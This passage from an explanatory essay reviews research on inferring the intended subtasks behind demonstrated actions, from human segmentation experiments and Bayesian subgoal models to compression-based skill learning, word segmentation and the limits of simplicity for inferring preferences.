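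Neither prediction was right, because each clue influenced both kinds of judgement. The students correctly gave the part-action before the sound by far the highest causal ratings. But they also rated the original actions as more likely causes than the other part-actions, although the film had shown that none of the original actions reliably produced a sound. They rated both the original actions and the part-action before the sound as more coherent than the other part-actions, with no significant difference between the two.

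The evidence that the sound made a part-action more coherent is weaker than the evidence for regularity. The t statistic, which measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, was 2.24 for the effect of the sound and 7.39 for the advantage of actions over ordinary part-actions. Everyone had also heard in advance that certain sequences would make the bottle play a sound, so some may have taken "goes together" to mean "makes the sound". That can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups gave clearly different ratings.

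Ratings also don't show where the students would have put the boundaries. A student can rate both twirl–feel–drink and drink–blow–look as coherent, but a segmentation must assign each drink to only one. The model did segment the motions, and it always selected the five-motion sequence as the cause, because selecting drink–blow–look alone would leave fragments on both sides. Buchsbaum and colleagues counted this as finding the part-action, because the shorter and longer sequences always occurred together before the sound. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people combine the two clues, but it doesn't test the model's exact boundaries.

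Effects may also influence what people do with a regularity once they have learned it. Monroy, Gerson and Hunnius (2018), in *Translating visual information into action predictions*, showed 43 students a device with six movable parts. Some pairs of movements always occurred together, and one pair switched on a light. The students learned to look to where the second movement of a pair would occur before it happened, whether a hand moved the parts or they seemed to move by themselves. But they were most likely to reproduce a pair, and to describe it afterwards, when a person's actions had switched on the light.

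### Which program does an observer attribute?

The bottle films had only one level of grouping, but people may see nested routines in what someone else does. Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018), in *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, studied such routines with Lightbot, the robot-programming game. Participants watched the robot solve a puzzle and tried to reconstruct the program behind its actions. They earned more for coming closer to the original program, so they had a reason to guess what its author had written.

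Ho and colleagues analysed programs by 77 participants that reproduced the robot's actions exactly. They compared these with a random sample of other programs that produced the same actions, in which every subroutine had at least two instructions and was called at least twice. Participants' programs were longer overall than the random ones, but had a shorter main program, fewer and longer subroutines, and less nesting. The researchers suggest that the main program may be like working memory, which holds little at once, while subroutines are like stored routines.

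They then tested whether a prior could tell participants' programs from random ones. A prior based only on length, which favoured shorter programs, failed on all five held-out portions of the data. A model with 12 features of program structure succeeded on all five. Being fitted to other participants' programs gave that model an advantage, but fitting would not make a preference for shorter programs work, because participants' programs tend to be longer than the random ones.

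The comparison counts against the idea that observers attribute the shortest program, but it is compatible with a looser preference for compact ones. It doesn't mean that people expect long programs in general. The sampling rule had already excluded many wasteful programs, including any with a subroutine called only once, though participants were free to write these. Some participants may also have been unable to find a shorter program.

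In one example, the shortest program was not the intended one. A person wrote the 33-instruction program that generated the robot's actions, but an algorithm found a 26-instruction program that did the same thing. Both had four routines, but the person had written a subroutine for reaching and crossing a flight of stairs, which the robot did only once. Ho and colleagues compared the structure of the programs and did not measure how often participants recovered the original, so their results describe what observers expect more than how well they infer a demonstrator's plan.

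### Assuming that people act efficiently

Observers also know that people usually avoid unnecessary effort. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) built this into a model of how people infer subgoals. They object that purely statistical methods have to learn a new sequence for every context, whereas a single subgoal can explain many routes.

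The model describes a worker in a warehouse who collects items and delivers them to a destination. Each delivery has an item list, which is the worker's sequence of subgoals. The same list can apply to many deliveries, and a Dirichlet process allows any number of lists. Given a list g, the probability of the worker's path s is

P(s | g) = product over all steps of P(next location | current location, current subgoal).

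A path that misses a subgoal has probability zero. Otherwise, the worker chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the move's value for reaching the current subgoal and β controls how reliably the worker picks the best move. To find the lists, the program repeatedly reassigns each path to an existing list or a new one and redraws each list to fit the paths assigned to it.

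Detours are the strongest evidence. Each step subtracts 2 points and β is 6, so a detour of two extra steps that nothing on the list explains has a probability of about e^−24, or 35 bits. Under the reuse rule, giving one of eight paths a new list takes about 9 bits and choosing among the 63 possible lists takes another 6, for a total of about 15, so a single detour can justify a new list.

A regularity is weaker evidence of intention when it could easily arise by coincidence. Suppose half of the shortest routes pass a certain item. A worker who needs the item will pass it on every trip, while one who doesn't need it and picks among these routes at random will pass it on four trips in a row only once in 16 cases. Passing a doorway that every route must use is no evidence that the worker intended to go there.

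To test the model, Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 adults eight paths for each of 22 warehouse jobs. Participants had to work out how many item lists the job had and what was on them. Workers could pick up extra items if this added no steps, so not every item they collected was on a list. The table compares four models by how well they predicted the proportion of participants who chose each list.

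| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal model | Efficient planning, with lists shared between paths | 0.973 |
| Independent | Efficient planning, with each path considered separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Puts every item collected on a path on its list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts how many paths include the items | 0.267 |

In one job, every path included item 5 along with other items, and workers went out of their way to reach it. Participants concluded that the list contained only item 5. The subgoal model produced the same result, while the other models produced additional lists. In another job, no worker made a detour. Participants still identified the two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, by judging which items appeared too often to be there by chance.

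Participants were uncertain about only a few lists, so the correlation of 0.973 mainly reflects agreement on clear cases, but the other models did much worse on the same cases. The comparison with the independent model is the most informative. That model makes the same assumption about planning but cannot share lists between paths, so its worse performance shows the value of reuse. None of the competing models learned recurring action sequences as Buchsbaum and colleagues' model does, so the experiment did not directly test the objection to statistical methods.

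The subgoal model still chooses a compact explanation of the recordings, since its posterior probability corresponds to a code length. But its description language includes places, goals and the effort of walking, and the number of repeated moves matters much less. The task also favored the model by matching its assumptions. Participants had learned the warehouse rules by doing an example job and knew that each worker followed a list.

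Nakahashi and colleagues also used simulated workers with known lists to test whether the inferred subgoals matched the workers' actual ones. A simulated helper watched part of a delivery and fetched an item it predicted the worker would need. After observing only a few earlier paths, it was almost as useful as a helper given the lists. This is good evidence that the method can recover subgoals from workers who always take the best route. People often take worse routes, and Nakahashi and colleagues describe their scenarios as extremely simple compared with real behaviour. They also note that people would tend to choose efficient sequences of subgoals, whereas their prior ignores efficiency.

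### Observers who agree but miss the dancer's steps

Monroy and Wagner compared the boundaries observers perceived in modern dance with those the performers intended. Modern dance is deliberate movement without familiar goals or objects, and its steps often have no common names. Six professional dancers each choreographed and performed a four-step dance lasting about 6.5 seconds, then repeated it with a pause after each step to mark the intended boundaries. The researchers set the number of steps, but the dancers decided what counted as a step.

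Fifty-five visitors to a science museum, nearly all with little or no dance training, watched the continuous versions and pressed a key at each boundary they saw. The researchers divided every dance into 12 intervals and calculated d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes intervals with an intended boundary from those without, and is zero if they can't tell them apart. The average was 0.50, reliably above zero but low. At that score, someone who pressed in 30 per cent of the intervals without an intended boundary would press in about 49 per cent of those with one. Observers marked nine of the 24 intended boundaries at high rates.

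Observers missed some of the dance's intended steps but still agreed well with one another. Their average agreement score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 to 0.67 in the earlier event segmentation studies that Monroy and Wagner cite. High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that they have found the actor's own divisions. Most of the places where many observers pressed were intended boundaries, so missed steps were the main problem. Two popular places matched no intended boundary. Both came just before the last step, and Monroy and Wagner suggest that people may have pressed early because they expected the dance to end.

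The dances also gave observers little repetition from which to learn the parts, because each lasted only a few seconds and had four different steps. Observers had to rely on what they already knew about movement. Of the physical features the researchers coded, only a jump significantly raised the chance of finding a boundary, with weaker evidence for a spin.

Jumping and spinning are familiar movements with everyday names, so Monroy and Wagner asked another 50 people to name any steps they could. Observers in the first experiment had been better at finding the steps that more people could name. Names might help people see boundaries, or clear boundaries might make steps easier to name. Familiarity could also make steps easier both to find and to name.

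The dancers tried to move in a seamless flow, which made the task harder. Observers may well do better with someone making breakfast, who leaves more clues, such as an open refrigerator or a full cup. But agreement about where to divide a movement doesn't require an actor with intentions. In an earlier experiment that Monroy and Wagner describe, adults consistently divided an animation of randomly moving dots, and their agreement generally fell when the researchers told them the dots were playing a game.

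## Why can the shortest description differ from the intended one, and what corrects it?

Observers can agree closely on boundaries that nobody intended, as they did with the randomly moving dots, and a compression method could also find such boundaries. The best reason to expect it to find the intended parts is that people reuse them. Someone who knows how to open a drawer will do it in much the same way in many tasks, and the Lightbot programs suggest that people also like plans with reusable parts. Each reuse leaves a repeat in the recordings, and naming the repeated stretch shortens the description.

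Chance is very unlikely to explain the repeats. The original XY example has 36 actions of four kinds, so there are 4³⁶ = 2⁷² possible sets of recordings. At most 2²⁵ of these consist of nine four-action blocks that each copy one of two routines, since there are 2⁸ choices for each routine and 2⁹ ways to arrange them. Random actions would therefore have this structure at most once in 2⁴⁷ cases, or about once in 140 trillion. But the repeats need not come from a plan, because a habit, the mechanics of an arm or the layout of a room can also make people repeat their actions.

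Whether the shortest description matches the intended one also depends on the recordings. The demonstrator must use each part often enough that defining it makes the total description shorter. For the first demonstration alone, XYX, the shortest description names X but spells out Y. It names Y only when we add the second demonstration, YXY. The parts must also occur in different combinations, and the description language must give short descriptions to the kinds of parts that people use when planning.

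### Parts that always occur together

Suppose the demonstrator has the same two routines but always does X and then Y. The three demonstrations are now XYXY, XY and XYXYXY. The table gives the total description lengths in the same eight-symbol language, first for these three demonstrations and then with a fourth, YX, added.

| Skills in the dictionary | Three demonstrations | With YX added |
|---|---|---|
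| None | 153 bits | 180 bits |
| X and Y | 75 bits | 84 bits |
| One fused skill, abacdbdc | 54 bits | 81 bits |
| X, Y and XY, with XY defined from the other two | 66 bits | 75 bits |

For the three demonstrations, the fused skill is 21 bits shorter than the demonstrator's two routines. More recordings of the same kind widen the gap, because each additional XY takes 9 bits with separate skills and 6 with the fused one.

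Adding a single recording of Y followed by X changes which description is shortest. If the dictionary contains only the fused skill XY, the new recording has to be encoded action by action, which takes 27 bits. With X, Y and XY all in the dictionary, it takes 9. X and Y are now used twice each, once in the definition of XY and once in the new recording, and two uses save just enough bits to offset the length of a four-action definition.

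XY stays in the dictionary because its six uses still save more length than its definition adds. Further recordings in other orders would not remove it, since this language reserves three names whether or not a description uses them. Varied recordings therefore reveal the parts, but they don't show that the demonstrator never thought of the pair as one routine, as they perhaps did after enough practice.

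Many tasks have a fixed order, such as opening a drawer before putting a cup in it, but a researcher can still record someone who finds the drawer already open. In the example, this means adding a demonstration of Y alone instead of YX. The shortest description then has two skills, one for Y and one for abac followed by Y. It takes 66 bits, compared with 69 for a description with only the fused skill. X gets no name, but there is now a boundary between X and Y.

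Fusion also happens with neural networks. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that LOVE, whose objective leaves out the length of the model, could still merge a whole demonstration into a single skill on hard tasks with many steps.

### How much the language can matter

The result for YX depended on the language allowing names inside definitions. Without that rule, the 75-bit description would not exist, and the fused skill alone would give the shortest description, at 81 bits.

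A theorem limits how much such choices can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in language U that prints the data x. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, concerns universal languages, meaning those that can express any computation. For any two of them, U and V, there is a constant c such that

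|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for all data x.

Putting an interpreter for V, written in the language U, in front of any V program gives a U program, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The interpreter doesn't depend on x, so its share of the total shrinks as the data grow.

For small datasets, the constant can easily decide the result. In the example above, the dictionary with separate parts beat the fused skill by only 6 bits, whereas an interpreter for John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, written in that language, takes a little over 200 bits, even though the language was designed to be extremely concise.

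More data can overcome the constant, but only if the two dictionaries encode that data at different lengths. Suppose some language put the separate parts at a 200-bit disadvantage. Having names for X and Y saves 18 bits on the recording YX, so a dozen recordings that each saved this much would make up for it. Each would have to arrange the parts in a new way, because a second fused skill could encode repeated copies of YX. A thousand more recordings of XY would not help, since XY is a single name in both dictionaries.

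The theorem is also weaker than it may look, for two reasons. First, it compares only the lengths of the shortest programs, and two programs of nearly equal length can divide behaviour quite differently, as Xu and colleagues found with their dictionaries. Second, it covers only universal languages, and most methods for finding skills use languages that are not universal. Fixed strings, for example, cannot react to the state, so there is no upper limit on how much longer a description using them can be than one using skills that can react.

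### Phrases mistaken for words

Speech offers a large test of these ideas because researchers have a much clearer idea of the correct units. *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) used 9,790 of parents' utterances to children aged 13 to 23 months. Each utterance was an unbroken string of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and the program had to find the word boundaries.

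Their first model is a unigram model, which generates each word independently of the one before. It follows the Dirichlet process's rule for reusing words and generates each new word phoneme by phoneme. This prior favours a small vocabulary of short words.

The table gives the results as percentages. A word counts as correct only if both its boundaries are right. The first row is for an earlier program by Brent, which also assumes that words are independent.

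| Model | Words, F1 | Boundary precision | Boundary recall | Vocabulary, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent's program | 68.2 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 52.4 |
| Unigram model | 53.8 | 92.4 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| Bigram model | 72.3 | 90.3 | 80.8 | 59.1 |
| Unigram model, shuffled words | 95.6 | 95.7 | 99.8 | 72.4 |

The unigram model under-segments. Nearly all of its boundaries are correct, but it misses 38 per cent of the true ones. About 30 per cent of the words it finds are really phrases, such as "what's that" and "do you".

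A better search would not fix this, because under the model the true segmentation has a code length about 11 per cent longer than that of the segmentation the program found. The error comes from the model's assumption that words occur independently of one another. When Goldwater and colleagues shuffled the words of the whole corpus, which made the assumption true, the same program got nearly every word right.

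Treating "what's that" as a single word shortens the description. Among the 33,399 words, "what's" occurs 569 times and "that" occurs 798 times, so an efficient code for independent words uses 5.9 bits for the first and 5.4 for the second. "That" follows "what's" 263 times. Coding each of these pairs as the single word "what'sthat" takes only about 7 bits, which saves roughly 900 bits over the corpus after allowing for the changed frequencies of the other words. Spelling out the new word's seven phonemes, which is done once, adds back only about 46 bits.

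In one test, Goldwater and colleagues gave the model the list of true words and made every other word at least about 100,000 times less likely. The model still treated some phrases as single words, and these made up 21 per cent of the words in its output. The penalty applies only when a phrase first enters the vocabulary, and the total gain in probability from reusing a common phrase is many times larger.

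Brent's program scored better because its search missed a shorter description. Under Brent's own model, the code for the program's answer is about 14 per cent longer than the code for the unigram model's answer, so a more thorough search would have made the program less accurate. A compression method can therefore score well for reasons other than compression.

The bigram model uses each word to help predict the next one. After "what's", the probability of "that" is 46 per cent, so "that" takes 1.1 bits there instead of 5.4. The two separate words now take about 7 bits together, the same as the fused word, so fusing them no longer saves bits. Boundary recall rose by almost 19 points, while precision fell by only two. Fused phrases dropped to 12 per cent of the words found.

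Some of the remaining errors are of the opposite kind, because the bigram model often treated endings such as the plural "s" as separate words. Changing one parameter, which controls how readily new pairs of words appear, can shift the model from placing too many boundaries to placing too few. The scores in the table come from the settings that gave the most accurate words. Someone with unlabelled demonstrations can't choose a setting this way, because they have no correct answers to compare against.

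LOVE's term n_s × H(z), like the unigram model, treats each skill name as independent of the one before it. In the recordings XYXY, XY and XYXYXY, naming two equally common skills takes 1 bit per name, or 12 bits in total, while naming the fused skill takes none. If the code can use the previous name, Y is certain after X and the 12 bits are no longer needed. The fused skill then has only a small advantage, because its definition is one symbol shorter. The HDP-HMM already uses the previous name, since it gives every skill its own list of likely successors.

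The fused phrases may not always be mistakes. Goldwater and colleagues note that adults run some of them together in speech, such as "did you", and may sometimes treat them as single units. The spaces between written words are another set of reference boundaries, but the speaker may not have planned every word separately.

### Rare steps and frequent habits

Naming a repeated sequence of actions can shorten a description, whatever caused the repetition. Suppose someone pushes up a sleeve in each of six recordings, using the same four actions each time, and in one recording also turns off the gas, which takes another four actions. In the XY language, a name for the sleeve habit saves 13 symbols, or 39 bits, while a name for turning off the gas adds 6 bits. Yet the person certainly meant to turn off the gas and may never have noticed pushing up the sleeve.

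More data helps with rare steps, but slowly. If a four-action step occurs in one recording out of a hundred, it takes about 200 recordings to collect the two uses needed to offset the length of its definition, and by then the habit has hundreds of uses.

*SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in written instructions. Some language-model agents keep documents of advice for themselves, also called skills, and add a warning or procedure whenever they learn something, so the documents grow long and repetitive. SkillZip looks for the shortest two-part description, which consists of a library of shared rules and procedures followed by the text that has to stay separate. As with skills in the XY language, a procedure enters the library only if its uses save more length than its definition adds.

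SkillZip must also keep every requirement in the original document covered. A warning that appears only once is therefore kept, even if tasks rarely trigger it. SkillZip is also not allowed to merge identical rules that apply under incompatible conditions. On average, it shortened the documents by 31.2 per cent, and agents scored 0.577 with the short versions and 0.570 with the full ones. These averages are only weak evidence that rare warnings are kept, because few test tasks are likely to trigger them.

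The guarantee covers only the requirements that a language model identified while reading the document. If the model is unsure about a passage, SkillZip copies it word for word. Bai and colleagues accept that this may leave the document longer than necessary, which is sensible when the alternative is losing a warning.

The constraint would need some changes to work for demonstrations. Lossless compression already keeps the actions of a rare step and loses only the boundary around them. A recording doesn't list which steps need a boundary, so a person would have to, perhaps in written instructions or in answer to a question. The constraint would add only 6 bits per protected step in the XY language. But it would do nothing about habits, because ensuring that the gas step has a name doesn't stop the sleeve habit from having one too.

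### Simplicity and intention

Habits are a case of a wider problem, which is that behaviour depends both on what people are trying to do and on how they go about it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem for preferences in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They write behaviour as

π = p(R),

where R is a reward function that represents the person's preferences, p is a planner that turns preferences into behaviour, and π is the resulting policy. An observer can learn at most π. Someone who eats ice cream every evening may like it and plan well. The same behaviour would result if the person hated ice cream and always did the opposite of what their preferences recommended, or had no preferences and acted on reflex.

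One might hope that simplicity would eliminate the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it cannot be relied on to do so:

1. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour can be used to compute π. The shortest description of π is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest such pair.
2. A description of π needs only a short addition to become a strange pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.
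3. This strange pair is therefore within a constant number of bits of the shortest pair that exists.

They also argue that the true pair is probably longer than the strange ones, because it contains information about the person's biases and wishes that the behaviour alone doesn't determine. Reversing the signs of both p and R adds only a few bits, so simplicity is little help in telling a person's preferences from their opposite.

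Part of the argument carries over to subtasks, with R as the demonstrator's list of subtasks and p as everything that turns the list into movement. The shortest program for the XY recordings contains abac as a routine. The program's length is about the same whether we count that routine as part of the plan (R) or as a motor habit (p), so compression can find the routine but can't determine which of the two it belongs to.

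An observer's assumptions about the planner can also change which subtasks the observer infers. Nakahashi and colleagues assumed that workers in their warehouse nearly always pick the best move, so a single unexplained detour could justify a new list of subgoals, which takes about 15 bits to describe. If β, which measures this reliability, were 1 instead of 6, the detour would take only about 6 bits, and the shorter explanation would be that the worker wandered.

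Subtasks are easier to recover than preferences in one important respect, because new situations can rule out many wrong decompositions. Armstrong and Mindermann's strange pairs still fit even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, whereas rival decompositions often agree only on the recordings made so far. For example, if an interruption makes Y pointless, someone who runs XY as a single fixed routine may carry on regardless, while someone with two separate routines can stop after X. New situations cannot rule out a wrong decomposition that leads to the same behaviour everywhere as the intended one.

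Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about people that cannot be inferred from behaviour, and this seems right for subtasks too. One could reply to their pessimism that nobody has to consider every conceivable planner, because researchers know a good deal about how people search, what they forget and how they describe their goals. If this knowledge narrows the options to realistic planners, simplicity can help to choose among them. The result then depends on whether the narrowing was correct, which cannot be judged from the shortness of the description. The theorem also doesn't prove that simplicity favours the strange explanations, since the constant could work in either direction.

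### Adding evidence about goals

Effects on the world, like the sound in the bottle films, provide evidence beyond the order of the actions. In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) used two other sources, where a movement is heading and the forces on the robot, to try to recover what they call the rationale behind a demonstration.

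In their method, each skill has a subgoal and a typical range of measurements, such as contact force and distance from an object. A moment probably belongs to a skill if its measurements fit and the movement leads efficiently to the subgoal. The number of skills is open, with the Chinese restaurant process as the prior. To judge efficiency, the method divides the value of the path that the demonstrator actually took to the subgoal by the value of the best path. With a reward only on arrival and a discount of γ per step, this ratio is

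ε = γ^(number of extra steps).

If γ is 0.95, a path with ten extra steps scores 0.60. The probability of the movement grows with exp(αε), where α represents how much the user trusts the demonstrator to be efficient. This is an assumption about the planner, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, and here it is at least explicit.

Willibald and Lee first tested the method on a simulated demonstration with four phases, in which a robot approaches a box, pushes it off a table, continues to a turning point and comes back. The method put 89.3 per cent of the moments in the right phase. A method that used only the measurements put 79.5 per cent in the right phase. It grouped the moments before the push with those after it, because the robot measured no force in either, and it missed the turning point. An older method that used only subgoals put 41.8 per cent in the right phase and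 assigned most of the recording to the final position.

The combination clearly helps, but how much is uncertain. There was only one demonstration, and the combination's lead over measurements alone shrinks to 79.2 against 77.3 when averaged over five measures of segmentation quality. The subgoal method also judged each action without considering the path that followed, so the missing forces may explain only part of its deficit.

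People guided a real robot's arm three times through picking up a box with a special gripper. The method assigned 74.9 per cent of the moments to the correct phase out of five, compared with 61.5 per cent for detecting sudden changes in force and 55.6 per cent for approximating the path by straight lines. The gripper largely determines these phases, because its slides must touch the box before they can move down, and its pins must not lock until the slides are in place. A person who knows the mechanism would probably plan in the same phases, so this is close to a best case for the method.

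Rare steps remain a problem because the method deletes any skill that doesn't occur in every demonstration. A precaution that someone takes only once must therefore become part of a neighbouring skill. Willibald and Lee instead add exceptions later. When the robot detects unfamiliar forces, it stops and asks a person to demonstrate a recovery, which it attaches to the skill where the trouble began. A rare step can then be included because a person deliberately demonstrated it, even if it isn't repeated.

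### Adding evidence from language

Language can supply some of what an observer knows about ordinary chores. LAST, a method developed by Fu and colleagues, first gives the language model GPT-4 the goal of a task and a written list of the actions, without any images. GPT-4, instructed to put no more than five actions in each piece, divides the list and describes each piece in words. For a task that involved heating a slice of apple, it divided 44 actions into 13 pieces, one of which was "pick up apple slice". A neural latent-variable model can then merge neighbouring pieces into skills but cannot split a piece.

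LAST includes an MDL term that penalises frequent changes of skill and uncertainty about which skill comes next. Instead of penalising model complexity, it limits the number of skills and discards rarely used ones after training. Fu and colleagues switch off the MDL term at the start of training, partly because it could otherwise push the model toward using one skill for the whole demonstration.

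The experiments measured success on new tasks, not the accuracy of the boundaries. In BabyAI, a grid world with written goals, agents succeeded on 43 per cent of tasks with the MDL term and 40 per cent without it, compared with 37 per cent for LOVE. The term helped on three of the five kinds of task and hurt on the other two.

In ALFRED, a simulated household, the weight of the term largely determined the number of skills. The highest weight left 4 or 5 skills, the middle one 9 or 11, and the lowest 15 or 20. Success on short subtasks was highest with 11 skills, at 52.1 per cent, but never fell below 47 per cent, so it is only weak evidence of how many skills there should be.

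The initial pieces from GPT-4 mattered much more than the compression. Fu and colleagues trained agents on six full household tasks. Without those pieces, the agents succeeded every time on the task that needed the fewest steps and never solved the other five.

Fu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's pieces with the steps that people had labelled in the dataset, usually four or five per demonstration, and performance got worse. They suggest that the human steps suit individual tasks but are too long to merge into skills that other tasks can use. LAST cannot split a piece, which put long steps at a disadvantage, and a method that could split them might do better. But with LAST, choosing skills by their success on new tasks would have favoured GPT-4's pieces over the human steps.
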